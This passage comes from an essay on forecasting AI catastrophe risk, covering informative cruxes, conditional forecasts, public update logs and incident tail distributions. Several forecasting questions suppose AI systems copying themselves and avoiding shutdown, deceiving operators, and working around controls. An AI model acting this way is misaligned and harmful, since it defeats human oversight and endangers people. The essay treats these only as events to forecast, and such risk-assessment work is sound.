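where D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart, so a question scores well if it has a fair chance of moving the estimate a long way.

Nora's incident comes to 0.0087 using natural logarithms. Being told outright whether the catastrophe will happen would teach her the most, and with her estimate at 6%, that would come to 0.227. The incident therefore gives her about 3.8% of the maximum.

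This is respectable by the standards of the experiment. For the worried group, the most informative question by 2030 was whether the alignment researchers would change their minds, worth 2.4% of the maximum to the median member. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would change theirs, worth 1.2%. If we instead take each person's own best question, the medians were 5.3% for the worried group and 9.5% for the sceptics. Several popular topics were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including economic growth, whether AI would become a partisan issue in America, and whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems.

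So each group's best question was about people like themselves. Participants probably meant that something important must have happened if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their estimates, not that they would copy their peers. Such a question is still a poor one for Nora to publish, because readers would learn whose opinion she respects but not what facts would matter to her. It may also be hard to settle, since one of the five researchers, Neel Nanda, has declined to give a p(doom).

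Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, value of discrimination, to find questions whose answers would bring two people closer together. It compares two people's current disagreement with the disagreement they should expect once the answer is known. The best question was the one in the table's first row, about whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, and no other question was the strongest for more than seven pairs.

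In one typical pair, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael, Blake began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the testers find these abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If the testers don't, Yael comes down to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that the testers would find the abilities, and Blake thought there was a 15% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

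The average of the two gaps, weighted by that 22%, is about 21.7 points, one point less than the original gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, which is the original gap less 5.35%, the reduction on their logarithmic measure of disagreement. On either calculation, the best crux that 22 people found in two months would close about 5% of the gap.

Even that small convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, Yael's possible later estimates must average 22.9%, so Yael should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely, and so expects Yael's estimate to fall and the gap to shrink to about 20.9 points. They could bet on whether Yael's estimate will fall.

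### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The participants also moved little during the project. By the end, the median sceptic was at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20%. Some of those who lowered their estimates attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had said. Lack of effort doesn't explain the small movement, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and afterwards each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

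A better explanation is that the two groups disagreed mainly about what happens after 2030. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. For the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. We could learn little from observations in the 2020s about whether a danger will arrive in the 2040s or the 2400s.

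A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%.

The participants may also have missed the best questions, and their rankings are shaky because each group had only eleven members. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the groups at random from the same people, a few questions stayed near the top, but the order of many others was mostly noise.

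### Asking experts for better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether structured interviews would produce more informative questions than forecasting websites do. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with today's estimate and branches on whether each named event happens. Each branch ends in a revised estimate.

The interviewers spoke to 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that would greatly change it. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, given the events before it on the tree. The interviewers usually asked about three dates, so an expert might name one warning sign for 2030, a more serious one for 2050 and a third for 2070. The experts didn't have to word the questions precisely,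 because a separate team turned their ideas into 75 resolvable forecasts. Each interviewee could earn $1,000 if one of theirs was among the most valuable.

Eight sceptical superforecasters then gave one-minute answers to all 75 questions. The organisers used these answers, and guesses about how worried experts would answer, to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list. They also rated ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. The measure was again the percentage of the maximum value of information.

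The highest score, 6.3%, went to a question about whether, by 2050, AI systems would kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of a repeat. The second-highest, 3.6%, went to a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems would be cutting off large numbers of people from their money, their vote, the internet or free movement. The top popular question scored 0.28%. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in forty. For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily produce that difference.

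The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions. Most of them had been selected for informativeness, partly by the same superforecasters, while the popular questions were chosen because many people had answered them. Two of the interview questions were drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, and one of those scored below most of the popular questions.

One person's answer can also dominate an average of eight. One superforecaster gave the question about people losing access to money and votes only a 0.5% chance of resolving yes, but would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it did. For that person, the question was worth 25% of the maximum. The average across all eight people was 3.6%, but it would have been about 0.5% without that person.

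McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers were small and the work was laborious. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to go through the questions afterwards and supply conditional probabilities. For most purposes, the researchers advise getting one or two questions from each interview. Nora could do something similar in an afternoon by asking one person who thinks her 6% is ridiculously high and another who thinks it is ridiculously low what they would have to see by 2030 to move closer to it.

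The first deadlines for the interview questions are in 2030, so nobody can yet say whether the superforecasters will change their estimates as they predicted. One of the adversarial collaboration's questions appears to have resolved "yes" early. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Hilbert problems or one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems by 2030. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem that its AI agents had found. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the formal ruling.

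The median worried participant had given this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%, so it surprised both groups. But neither group had expected it to change their risk estimates much. The worried group's median risk was slightly lower if the answer was yes than if it was no, and the sceptics' was 0.12% if yes and 0.10% if no. A participant who now cites the proof as a reason for alarm can look up what they said in 2023. They might have a good explanation, since "by 2030" covers both a solution in 2026 and one in December 2029, and the earlier one would be stronger evidence of fast progress. Nora can avoid this problem by saying in advance whether the timing of an event would affect her estimate.

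### Should one event move a careful estimate?

An experienced author may reply that no single event in the next two years should change a well-considered estimate by much, because someone who has thought about AI for a decade has already allowed for accidents, new models and new laws. The conditional trees project gives this some support, since its experts got about nine times as much information from questions with deadlines between 2040 and 2070 as from questions with a 2030 deadline.

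I think the reply is right but incomplete, because the author can put a number on "not by much." Suppose an author at 6% says that an incident like Nora's would raise the estimate only to 6.5%. If the incident has a 30% chance of happening, its absence would lower the estimate to about 5.8%. Readers then know that this author considers accidents nearly irrelevant, and can hold the author to that view when an accident happens and the author is tempted to use it in an argument.

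Several small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose Nora named three events, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.94, and each independent of the others once we know whether a catastrophe is coming. If all three happened, her odds would rise by a factor of about 7.3 and her estimate would go from 6% to 32%. Real warning signs are seldom so independent, so multiplying their ratios could count the same bad news three times and seriously overstate the risk. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking seven superforecasters about every combination of four events, two with deadlines in 2030 and two in 2050. The forecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise by a factor of 10.7, to about 10%, if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

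Some events would change an estimate a great deal but are too unlikely to score well on value of information. Rosenberg and colleagues call them red flags if they would raise the estimate and green flags if they would lower it. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had caused two disasters, the second larger than the first, but gave this only about a 0.2% chance. The worried group would have lowered its estimate from 25% to 2% if there had been a solution to the alignment problem that most experts accepted in principle, and gave this a 5% chance.

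An author loses little by publishing a red flag. If Nora names an event that has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her estimate from 6% to 40%, its absence lowers the estimate by only about a third of a percentage point. Readers also learn what she thinks the early stages of a catastrophe would look like. If an author can't name any event before the catastrophe, however unlikely, that would change the estimate, readers can't learn from experience whether the estimate is right.

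### What a conditional forecast can't tell you

Nora would raise her estimate to 11% after an incident mainly because it would reveal that developers control their systems badly. If a company prevented one particular accident, or hid it, the bad control would remain. So although Nora's estimate would be 3.9% without an incident, a politician can't conclude that preventing one would cut the risk by about seven points. The incident might even make people safer by alarming them into taking precautions, and Nora's 11% already includes her guess about that.

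Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses elections to illustrate the same problem. A forecaster may correctly say that a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win, because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already going wrong. That forecast doesn't show whether a Democratic victory harms the economy. Rosenberg and colleagues raise a similar possibility about AI laws. A forecaster might be more worried in a future where Congress has passed strict rules, simply because something frightening must have persuaded Congress to act. Most of their participants seemed to take into account everything the event would imply, so their answers can't show which policies would help.

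People may also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said the same. One of the worried participants would have raised their estimate to 60%, reasoning that AI that useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Another would have lowered theirs to 1%, reasoning that growth on this scale would show that people had learned to control very capable systems. If either had said only that they were watching economic growth closely, readers could not have told which way that participant's estimate would move.

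Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence on whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and some of their data suggests that these forecasts are unstable. They asked about the two escalating disasters twice, once as a ten-minute question and once as an hour-long one. In the ten-minute version, the worried group's median rose to 37% if the disasters happened. In the hour-long version it was 17%, lower than most of the group's starting estimates, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Nora's incident is of the same general kind, so readers have reason to trust her 11% a good deal less than her 6%.

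Skill at ordinary forecasting questions doesn't guarantee skill at conditional ones. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, about a year before he wrote in November 2026, they did significantly worse, apparently because they hadn't fully understood the questions. Experts he spoke to thought that current systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters at this. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts. Unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

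Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the possible outcomes happens. If 2028 ends without an incident, nobody will find out whether Nora would have changed her estimate to 11% after one.

### Keeping to what one said

Even when the event happens, the person who named it in advance can decide, without being dishonest, that it means something else. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many worried participants expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. During the project, governments began to take AI risk more seriously, and three of the participants lowered their estimates partly for that reason, one of them from 60% to 30%. They had apparently misjudged what would change their estimates, though they might answer that a broad change in political mood was different from any of the policies they had been asked about.

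Nora has left herself similar room. Her definition covers both a power failure caused by a badly tested scheduling program and an AI system that deceives its operators and poisons a water supply. These would affect her estimate differently, and 11% is only her average over all qualifying incidents. After a power failure, she could reasonably say that she had been thinking of something worse.

She deals with this by dividing the incident into two cases in advance. She thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that investigators would conclude that the AI system had worked around its operators' attempts to control it, and her estimate would then be 20%. Otherwise, she would regard the incident as a more ordinary malfunction, and her estimate would be 8%. The average is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 8% = 11%, so her other figures don't need to change.

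She would be foolish to promise to adopt exactly 8% or 20% whatever else she learns, because she can't foresee everything. A new method for checking AI systems' actual goals, for instance, might become available in the same month as the accident. So she promises to publish the figure she committed to beside the one she believes by then, and to explain any difference by naming something she learned that the commitment didn't cover. She can't explain a difference by saying that the accident was only a software fault, because she has already said that a software fault would take her to 8%.

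## Keeping a dated public log of updates

Nora has promised to print the figure she committed to beside the one she later believes. That promise means little unless readers can still find the first figure in 2028, in the words she used. An update log keeps the old estimate when an author adds a new one. Overwriting the estimate on a web page destroys that evidence, even if the author doesn't mean to hide anything.

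Each entry gives the date, the definition of the event in the same words as before, the old estimate and the new one. It also separates what the author has learned about the world from what the author has merely reconsidered. Suppose 2027 ends without an incident of the kind Nora named, which takes her from 6% to 5%, as she calculated in advance. In the same year a critic persuades her that losing control of AI would be deadlier than she had assumed, and she raises her fourth step from 50% to 60%. Her entry might look like this:

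| Item | Entry for 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Event and condition | Same wording as in the first entry |
| Previous estimate | 6% |
| Change from evidence | −1.0 points: no qualifying incident in 2027 |
| Change from rethinking | +0.8 points: step 4 raised from 50% to 60% |
| New estimate | 5.8% |
| Steps now | 80%, 27%, 37% and 60%, plus 1.0% for other paths |
| Next entry due | 31 March 2028 |
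| Fixed copy | Public web archive, same day |

A reader who saw only the change from 6% to 5.8% would conclude that Nora had learned nothing all year. The split also helps critics focus their objections, since they can check whether an incident happened but have to argue about step 4.

The size of each share depends on which update Nora calculates first. If she had applied the critic's argument first, it would have raised her estimate to 7.0%, and the quiet year would have lowered it by 1.2 points instead of 1.0. She always applies the evidence to her old reasoning first, because that produces the figure she committed to and lets readers check whether she kept her word.

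The fixed copy has to be somewhere Nora can't alter it, such as a web archive or the inboxes of a few hundred subscribers. Some forecasters publish only a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a text and that changes if even one letter of the text changes. A hash posted today can later prove that the text existed today. But a forecaster could post hashes of twelve different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so publishing the text is better.

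### The AI Futures Project's record

The fullest public example is the log kept by the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The group records when it expects AI to gain various abilities but not how likely it thinks catastrophe is, so the log is mainly relevant to the first of Nora's four steps.

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, become superintelligent and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the whole team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years, but that Kokotajlo's median (the date by which he gave a 50% chance) had moved later by the time they published. The table shows both men's medians from then on. AGI here means AI at least as good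 as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Coding counts as automated once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
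| April 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

Some of the movement came from rethinking. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model had. Much of the difference came from their revised judgement that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding.

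The April 2026 entry, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates earlier again and listed the reasons. METR had released a new version of its measure of how long a software task AI systems can complete, along with results for new models. After reexamining older results, Kokotajlo and Lifland also changed their estimate of how long this task length takes to double, from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo had thought that automating coding would require AI that could usually complete tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

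This is a better account than most forecasters give, but it mixes new data with new opinions about old data, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to Kokotajlo's shift of about a year and a half. With a computer model, the authors could have estimated each contribution by changing one input at a time and rerunning it.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and two new forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all the methods gave similar dates. They also clarified that their forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a reader who expects governments to slow AI down should expect later dates than theirs.

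Less than three months later, they were badly surprised. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. They compared this with their earlier forecasts. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

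Nobody could have calculated the 4% if the group had published only a median in August. The full distribution let readers see how wrong the model had been, and the group used it to measure its own error. It also admitted that it had written the entry quickly and had reached no strong conclusion about why the model failed. The evidence was uncertain too, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

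A big change in a stated probability can be a reasonable response to a big surprise. It would be more worrying if the log changed sharply at every product launch but barely moved after an event that had been given a one-in-twenty-five chance. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

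### What the newspapers made of it

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his AI timeline. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorts the mistakes in these articles by type.

Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Others compared the year the group had once thought most likely with a later figure based on medians. The most likely year and the median can be far apart even within a single forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next eight years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. A journalist who quoted the first figure last year and the second this year would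 report a delay of more than three years, even though the forecast had not changed.

Several articles also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo, because the model's website used Lifland's settings by default, although the site explained this. The mistake mattered because the two men's medians for AGI were about four years apart. The group accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians prominently, and they changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. According to a reply in the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they wrote to every publication, and the only one that answered denied that anything was wrong.

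The journalists were right that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030. An author can prevent mistakes like theirs by putting the old and new values of the same statistic in one sentence, with the name of the person who holds them.

The January post also reconstructs the two men's earlier forecasts, back to 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland, and shows that people who don't keep a log can forget their reasons and even their numbers. Lifland's median for AGI fell from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why. He has also forgotten why it fell to 2035 a few months later. The figure of 2070 for Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast is a guess based on his having once given a 30% chance to human-level AI by 2040.

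### Who logs the chance of catastrophe

A reader of the January post asked how the group's p(doom) had changed over the same period. Someone, apparently one of the authors, replied that he didn't track it as closely as his forecasts of when AI would arrive and how fast it would then improve. He thought the news about how governments and companies were handling AI had been mostly bad, while the news about technical safety work had been good on average. He usually said the two roughly cancelled out.

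That answer would have made a good log entry. An estimate can stay the same because two large changes cancelled out, and a reader who disagreed about the good news would want to know that. So Nora makes an entry on every scheduled date, even when her total hasn't changed.

Robins, the blogger whose p(doom) is 17.42%, comes closer to keeping such a log, with two estimates a year apart. For the first, he gave probabilities to eleven claims about why AI might not cause doom and combined them into a p(doom) of about 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, so he lowered it to 3.38% by applying several discounts for bias and for considerations the model had missed. The second estimate was higher partly because he had changed his mind about some of the eleven claims. But the discounts had divided the first figure by about eleven, so a modest change to them could have moved the estimate as much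 as any news about AI. An entry for an estimate like this should give the figure before and after the discounts.

Carlsmith's record consists of his original 5% estimate and a dated note raising it to more than 10%. We can't learn much about how a person changes their mind from two estimates, but we could from a longer log.

### Which changes an author can foresee

Nora's possible later estimates have to average out to today's, but she can still predict which way her estimate will probably move. She is 70% sure that it will be lower at the end of 2028, because she thinks there is a 70% chance of no incident. People sometimes assume that the direction of a change must be unpredictable, and Carlsmith explains why this is wrong in a May 2023 essay on predictable updating. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming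 more confident. The small chance of a large fall balances the large chance of a small rise.

Even people who think catastrophe unlikely may be right to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will learn this from a sign a mile ahead. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% in a mile, when you see no sign.

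Someone who thinks powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe is in a similar position. They can expect to become more worried as AI improves, but only a little. If the missing sign moves them from 8% to 50%, they must have learned something else about the waterfall, or they never believed their 10%.

Carlsmith also states the general form of the limit that applied to the sceptic at 0.1%: nobody should give more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will one day be x times as high. Robins's second figure was about 5.2 times his first, so if he trusted his first figure, he should have given at most a 19% chance that his estimate would ever reach the second. The increase doesn't discredit him, since events with a 19% chance are common.

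A probability with a fixed deadline also changes predictably as time passes. If the risk were the same every year and 2038 ended without a catastrophe, Nora's 6% would have fallen to about 3% because half the time had gone, even though AI would be no safer per year than before. Once this effect is large enough to notice, she should list it separately in the entry.

Logs of predicted dates, like the AI Futures Project's, are harder to test than logs of probabilities. If a forecaster believes that AGI has the same 6.7% chance of arriving in every year until it comes, the forecaster's median is always ten years away and moves one year later in every year without AGI. These shifts are not mistakes, though a hostile reader could call them a long series of failed predictions. To check for mistakes, a reader needs the forecaster's probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2035, at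 each update.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A reader can also use a log of someone's probabilities for a fixed event to test whether that person changes their mind too much. The test comes from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019). It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. If someone responds to evidence consistently, their expected movement must equal the expected fall in their uncertainty.

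Suppose you will toss a fair coin twice and want to track the chance of two heads. The chance starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and stays there, so the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the two tosses removed.

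The general proof takes two lines. Let p be today's probability and q the next one, and use the fact that the average of q must be p:

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

Nora can check her own plans this way. By the end of 2028, if she learns nothing except whether the incident happened, she will have moved from 6% up to 11%, with a probability of 0.3, or down to 3.857% (the 3.9% before rounding), with a probability of 0.7. Her expected movement is

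0.3 × 0.05² + 0.7 × 0.02143² = 0.00107

Her uncertainty is now 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564. It would be 0.0979 after an incident and 0.0371 without one, for an average of 0.0553, so the expected fall is also 0.00107. The equality holds only on average, because an incident would make her less certain by moving her to 11%, which is closer to 50% than 6% is.

A forecaster whose estimate swings for years without settling has probably been overreacting to news or forgetting older evidence. One who becomes nearly certain with hardly any movement has more likely been ignoring surprises or reading everything as confirmation. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. In prices from a large sports-betting market, the excess was only about 5%.

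### Why one short log can't convict anyone

If Nora is consistent, her expected movement between now and 2050 can't exceed her present uncertainty of 0.0564. A total twenty times as large, about 1.13, would have at most a 5% chance, so a reader who saw it could fairly accuse her of overreacting. But each swing between 6% and 11% adds only 0.0025. She would have to swing about 450 times to reach 1.13, which would take more than a century at four entries a year. Even a single leap from 6% to 100% would add only 0.88.

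It is even harder to show that someone has moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If the chance of a gaffe is tiny each day but adds up to 50% over the campaign, an observer's confidence that he will win rises gradually from 50% to 100% as days pass without one. Fifty steps of one percentage point add up to a movement of only 0.005, although the uncertainty falls by 0.25. A perfectly consistent observer would update this way whenever the politician wins, even though it looks like blind loyalty to him.

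Readers therefore need many records. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement across all records is at least 3. It would take about 2,800 questions like Nora's, with an average movement of 0.00107, to reach that total. A hundred people logging probabilities for the same catastrophe wouldn't count as a hundred independent cases, since they would all be reacting to the same news.

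A more practical approach is to test the same person on ordinary questions. In the geopolitical data, people who revised their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. The correlation was 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. So if Nora revises her forecasts about elections and wars too much, readers have some reason to discount sharp changes in her AI forecast, although the data don't show whether the habit carries over to such an unusual question.

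Passing the test wouldn't show that Nora's estimate is right, because the test detects only faults in how people change their estimates. Someone who starts from false assumptions and reasons consistently will pass, and so will someone who never looks at a category of evidence.

### How logs go wrong

An author can change an old entry without telling readers. The AI Futures Project avoids this by marking its additions. Its December 2025 post has a note labelled "Added Jan 2026", and its January post now opens with a pointer to the April forecasts. Readers would notice an unmarked change to one of Nora's entries only if they compared it with the archived copy, so she should mark corrections in the same way and leave the original words visible.

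A change in the event being forecast is harder to notice. The AI Futures Project has switched its main milestone twice, from a "superhuman coder" to the somewhat weaker standard of automated coding, and then in November 2026 to the superhuman AI researcher. There were sensible reasons for these changes, but they can mislead someone who reads only the headline dates. In August, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, and he gave the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November he expected the superhuman AI researcher during 2027. His forecast for that milestone had moved earlier, but the headline date was in 2027 both times. An author who needs a new definition should forecast both the old event and the new one for several entries, so that readers can connect the two series.

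An author may also publish updates only when it suits them. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but the second came late because the authors were busy with other publications and changes to their model. The alarming one in November came early because they thought it urgent. These are ordinary reasons, but the same habit would distort Nora's log. Suppose she announces 11% as soon as an incident happens, but never gets round to publishing her lower estimate if none does. Her published figure at the end of 2028 will then average 7.5% (0.3 × 11% + 0.7 × 6%), although her real beliefs average 6%.

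Augenblick and Rabin note that selective publication doesn't spoil their test if someone eventually adds the outcome to the end of the record. For Nora's event, that could take until 2050. Publishing on fixed dates solves the problem much sooner, and she can still publish an extra entry when something dramatic happens.

Updating too often adds noise from changes in mood. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems suspiciously specific. If moods like these typically shift Nora's answer by two percentage points either way, they add about 0.0008 of movement each time she makes an entry. Over eight quarterly entries that comes to 0.0064, six times the movement she expects from learning whether an incident has happened. She can reduce this noise by writing down an answer on several days and publishing the average.

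If every revision produces a headline about an expert backing down, authors will stop revising their estimates. They can defend a revision by showing that they said to expect it. The AI Futures Project opened its April 2026 entry with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Nora can give a number as well. If she lowers her estimate to 3.9% at the end of 2028, she can point to a two-year-old entry in which she gave that change a 70% chance.

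Some revisions are admissions of error, and a public record can make authors reluctant to admit one. They may move from 0.1% to 1% when they now believe 10%, because a hundredfold increase would make their earlier reasoning look foolish. Carlsmith thinks embarrassment and loyalty to one's own side keep people from changing their minds more than respect for consistency does. He advises someone in this position to say "oops" and give the new number. In a log, that means writing 10% and recording nearly all of the change as rethinking.

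## Choosing nearer forecasts that bear on catastrophe

Only one forecast about the world in Nora's log will resolve before 2050. She gives a 30% chance that an unintended AI incident will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $2.2 billion of damage by the end of 2028. A critic deciding how far to trust her 6% needs more forecasts like this one, and a reason to think they are relevant to the catastrophe.

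Nora can supply that reason in three ways. She can forecast events on the path her decomposition describes, forecast smaller harms of the same kind as the catastrophe, or answer questions that test her judgement but have no direct link to the catastrophe.

### Forecasting the early steps

Nora's first step is the arrival of powerful AI by 2050. Suppose she adds a forecast, with a 50% chance, that by the end of 2028 an AI system will complete, at least half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a year. If this happens, she will raise the probability of her first step from 80% to 90%, which would bring her total to 6.6%. If it doesn't, she will lower that probability to 70%, which would bring her total to 5.4%.

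This method assumes that the catastrophe would follow the path she has described. Even if it did, a question equally likely to resolve either way moves her total by only 0.6 points, because she was already fairly sure of the first step. The steps people disagree about most also tend to come late. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed mainly over whether people would recover from an AI disaster, which nobody can observe before one happens.

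Her second step, that developers deploy power-seeking systems, affects the total more but is harder to turn into a question. She might ask whether a developer will withdraw a widely used system after finding that it pursued unintended aims, but somebody would have to judge what the system's aims were.

Even a question about a public act can exclude relevant events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models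 were already public.

### Forecasting smaller harms

Small disasters happen more often than large ones, and for some kinds of disaster the frequency falls with size in a regular way. Earthquakes, for example, become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, a pattern called the Gutenberg–Richter law. If AI disasters followed a similar law, a forecaster could count the small ones and estimate the chance of a huge one.

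The usual formula is a power law. If N(x) is the expected number of incidents that kill at least x people, then

N(x) = N(1,000) × (x / 1,000)^(−α)

where α determines how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. Nora's 30% over two years implies about 0.18 incidents a year, or about 4.3 by the end of 2050 if the rate stays the same. For simplicity, suppose that all of them kill at least 1,000 people. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800,000 times that threshold. The table shows the chance of an incident that large by 2050 under four assumptions about the tail, the part of the curve that covers the rare, very large events.

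| Assumed tail | Effect of a tenfold rise in deaths | Chance that an incident kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.31 | 2 times rarer | 6% |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 3 times rarer | 0.5% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 10 times rarer | 1 in 190,000 |
| Lognormal, median 10 deaths | Ever larger drops | 1 in 300 million |

So the same forecast of small incidents can support a risk of 6% or of 1 in 300 million. The number of incidents matters far less, since doubling it would at most double any figure in the last column.

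Data on small incidents would not quickly show which curve fits better. I set the lognormal curve to match the second power law at two points, so that on both curves incidents that kill at least 1,000 people are a tenth as common as those that kill at least 10. Of the incidents that kill at least 10 people, 32% kill at least 100 on the power law and 41% do on the lognormal. An analyst would need roughly a hundred such incidents to tell the curves apart, yet their estimates for incidents that kill at least a tenth of humanity differ by a factor of more than a million.

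Safety analyses of nuclear plants have underestimated the probability of extreme losses. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the losses these analyses predict with the losses from 125 incidents between 1957 and 2011. The predicted tail was thin enough for the average loss to be finite. In the actual record, the tail exponent α was 1 or less, so the largest accident so far tends to dominate the total and there is no stable average.

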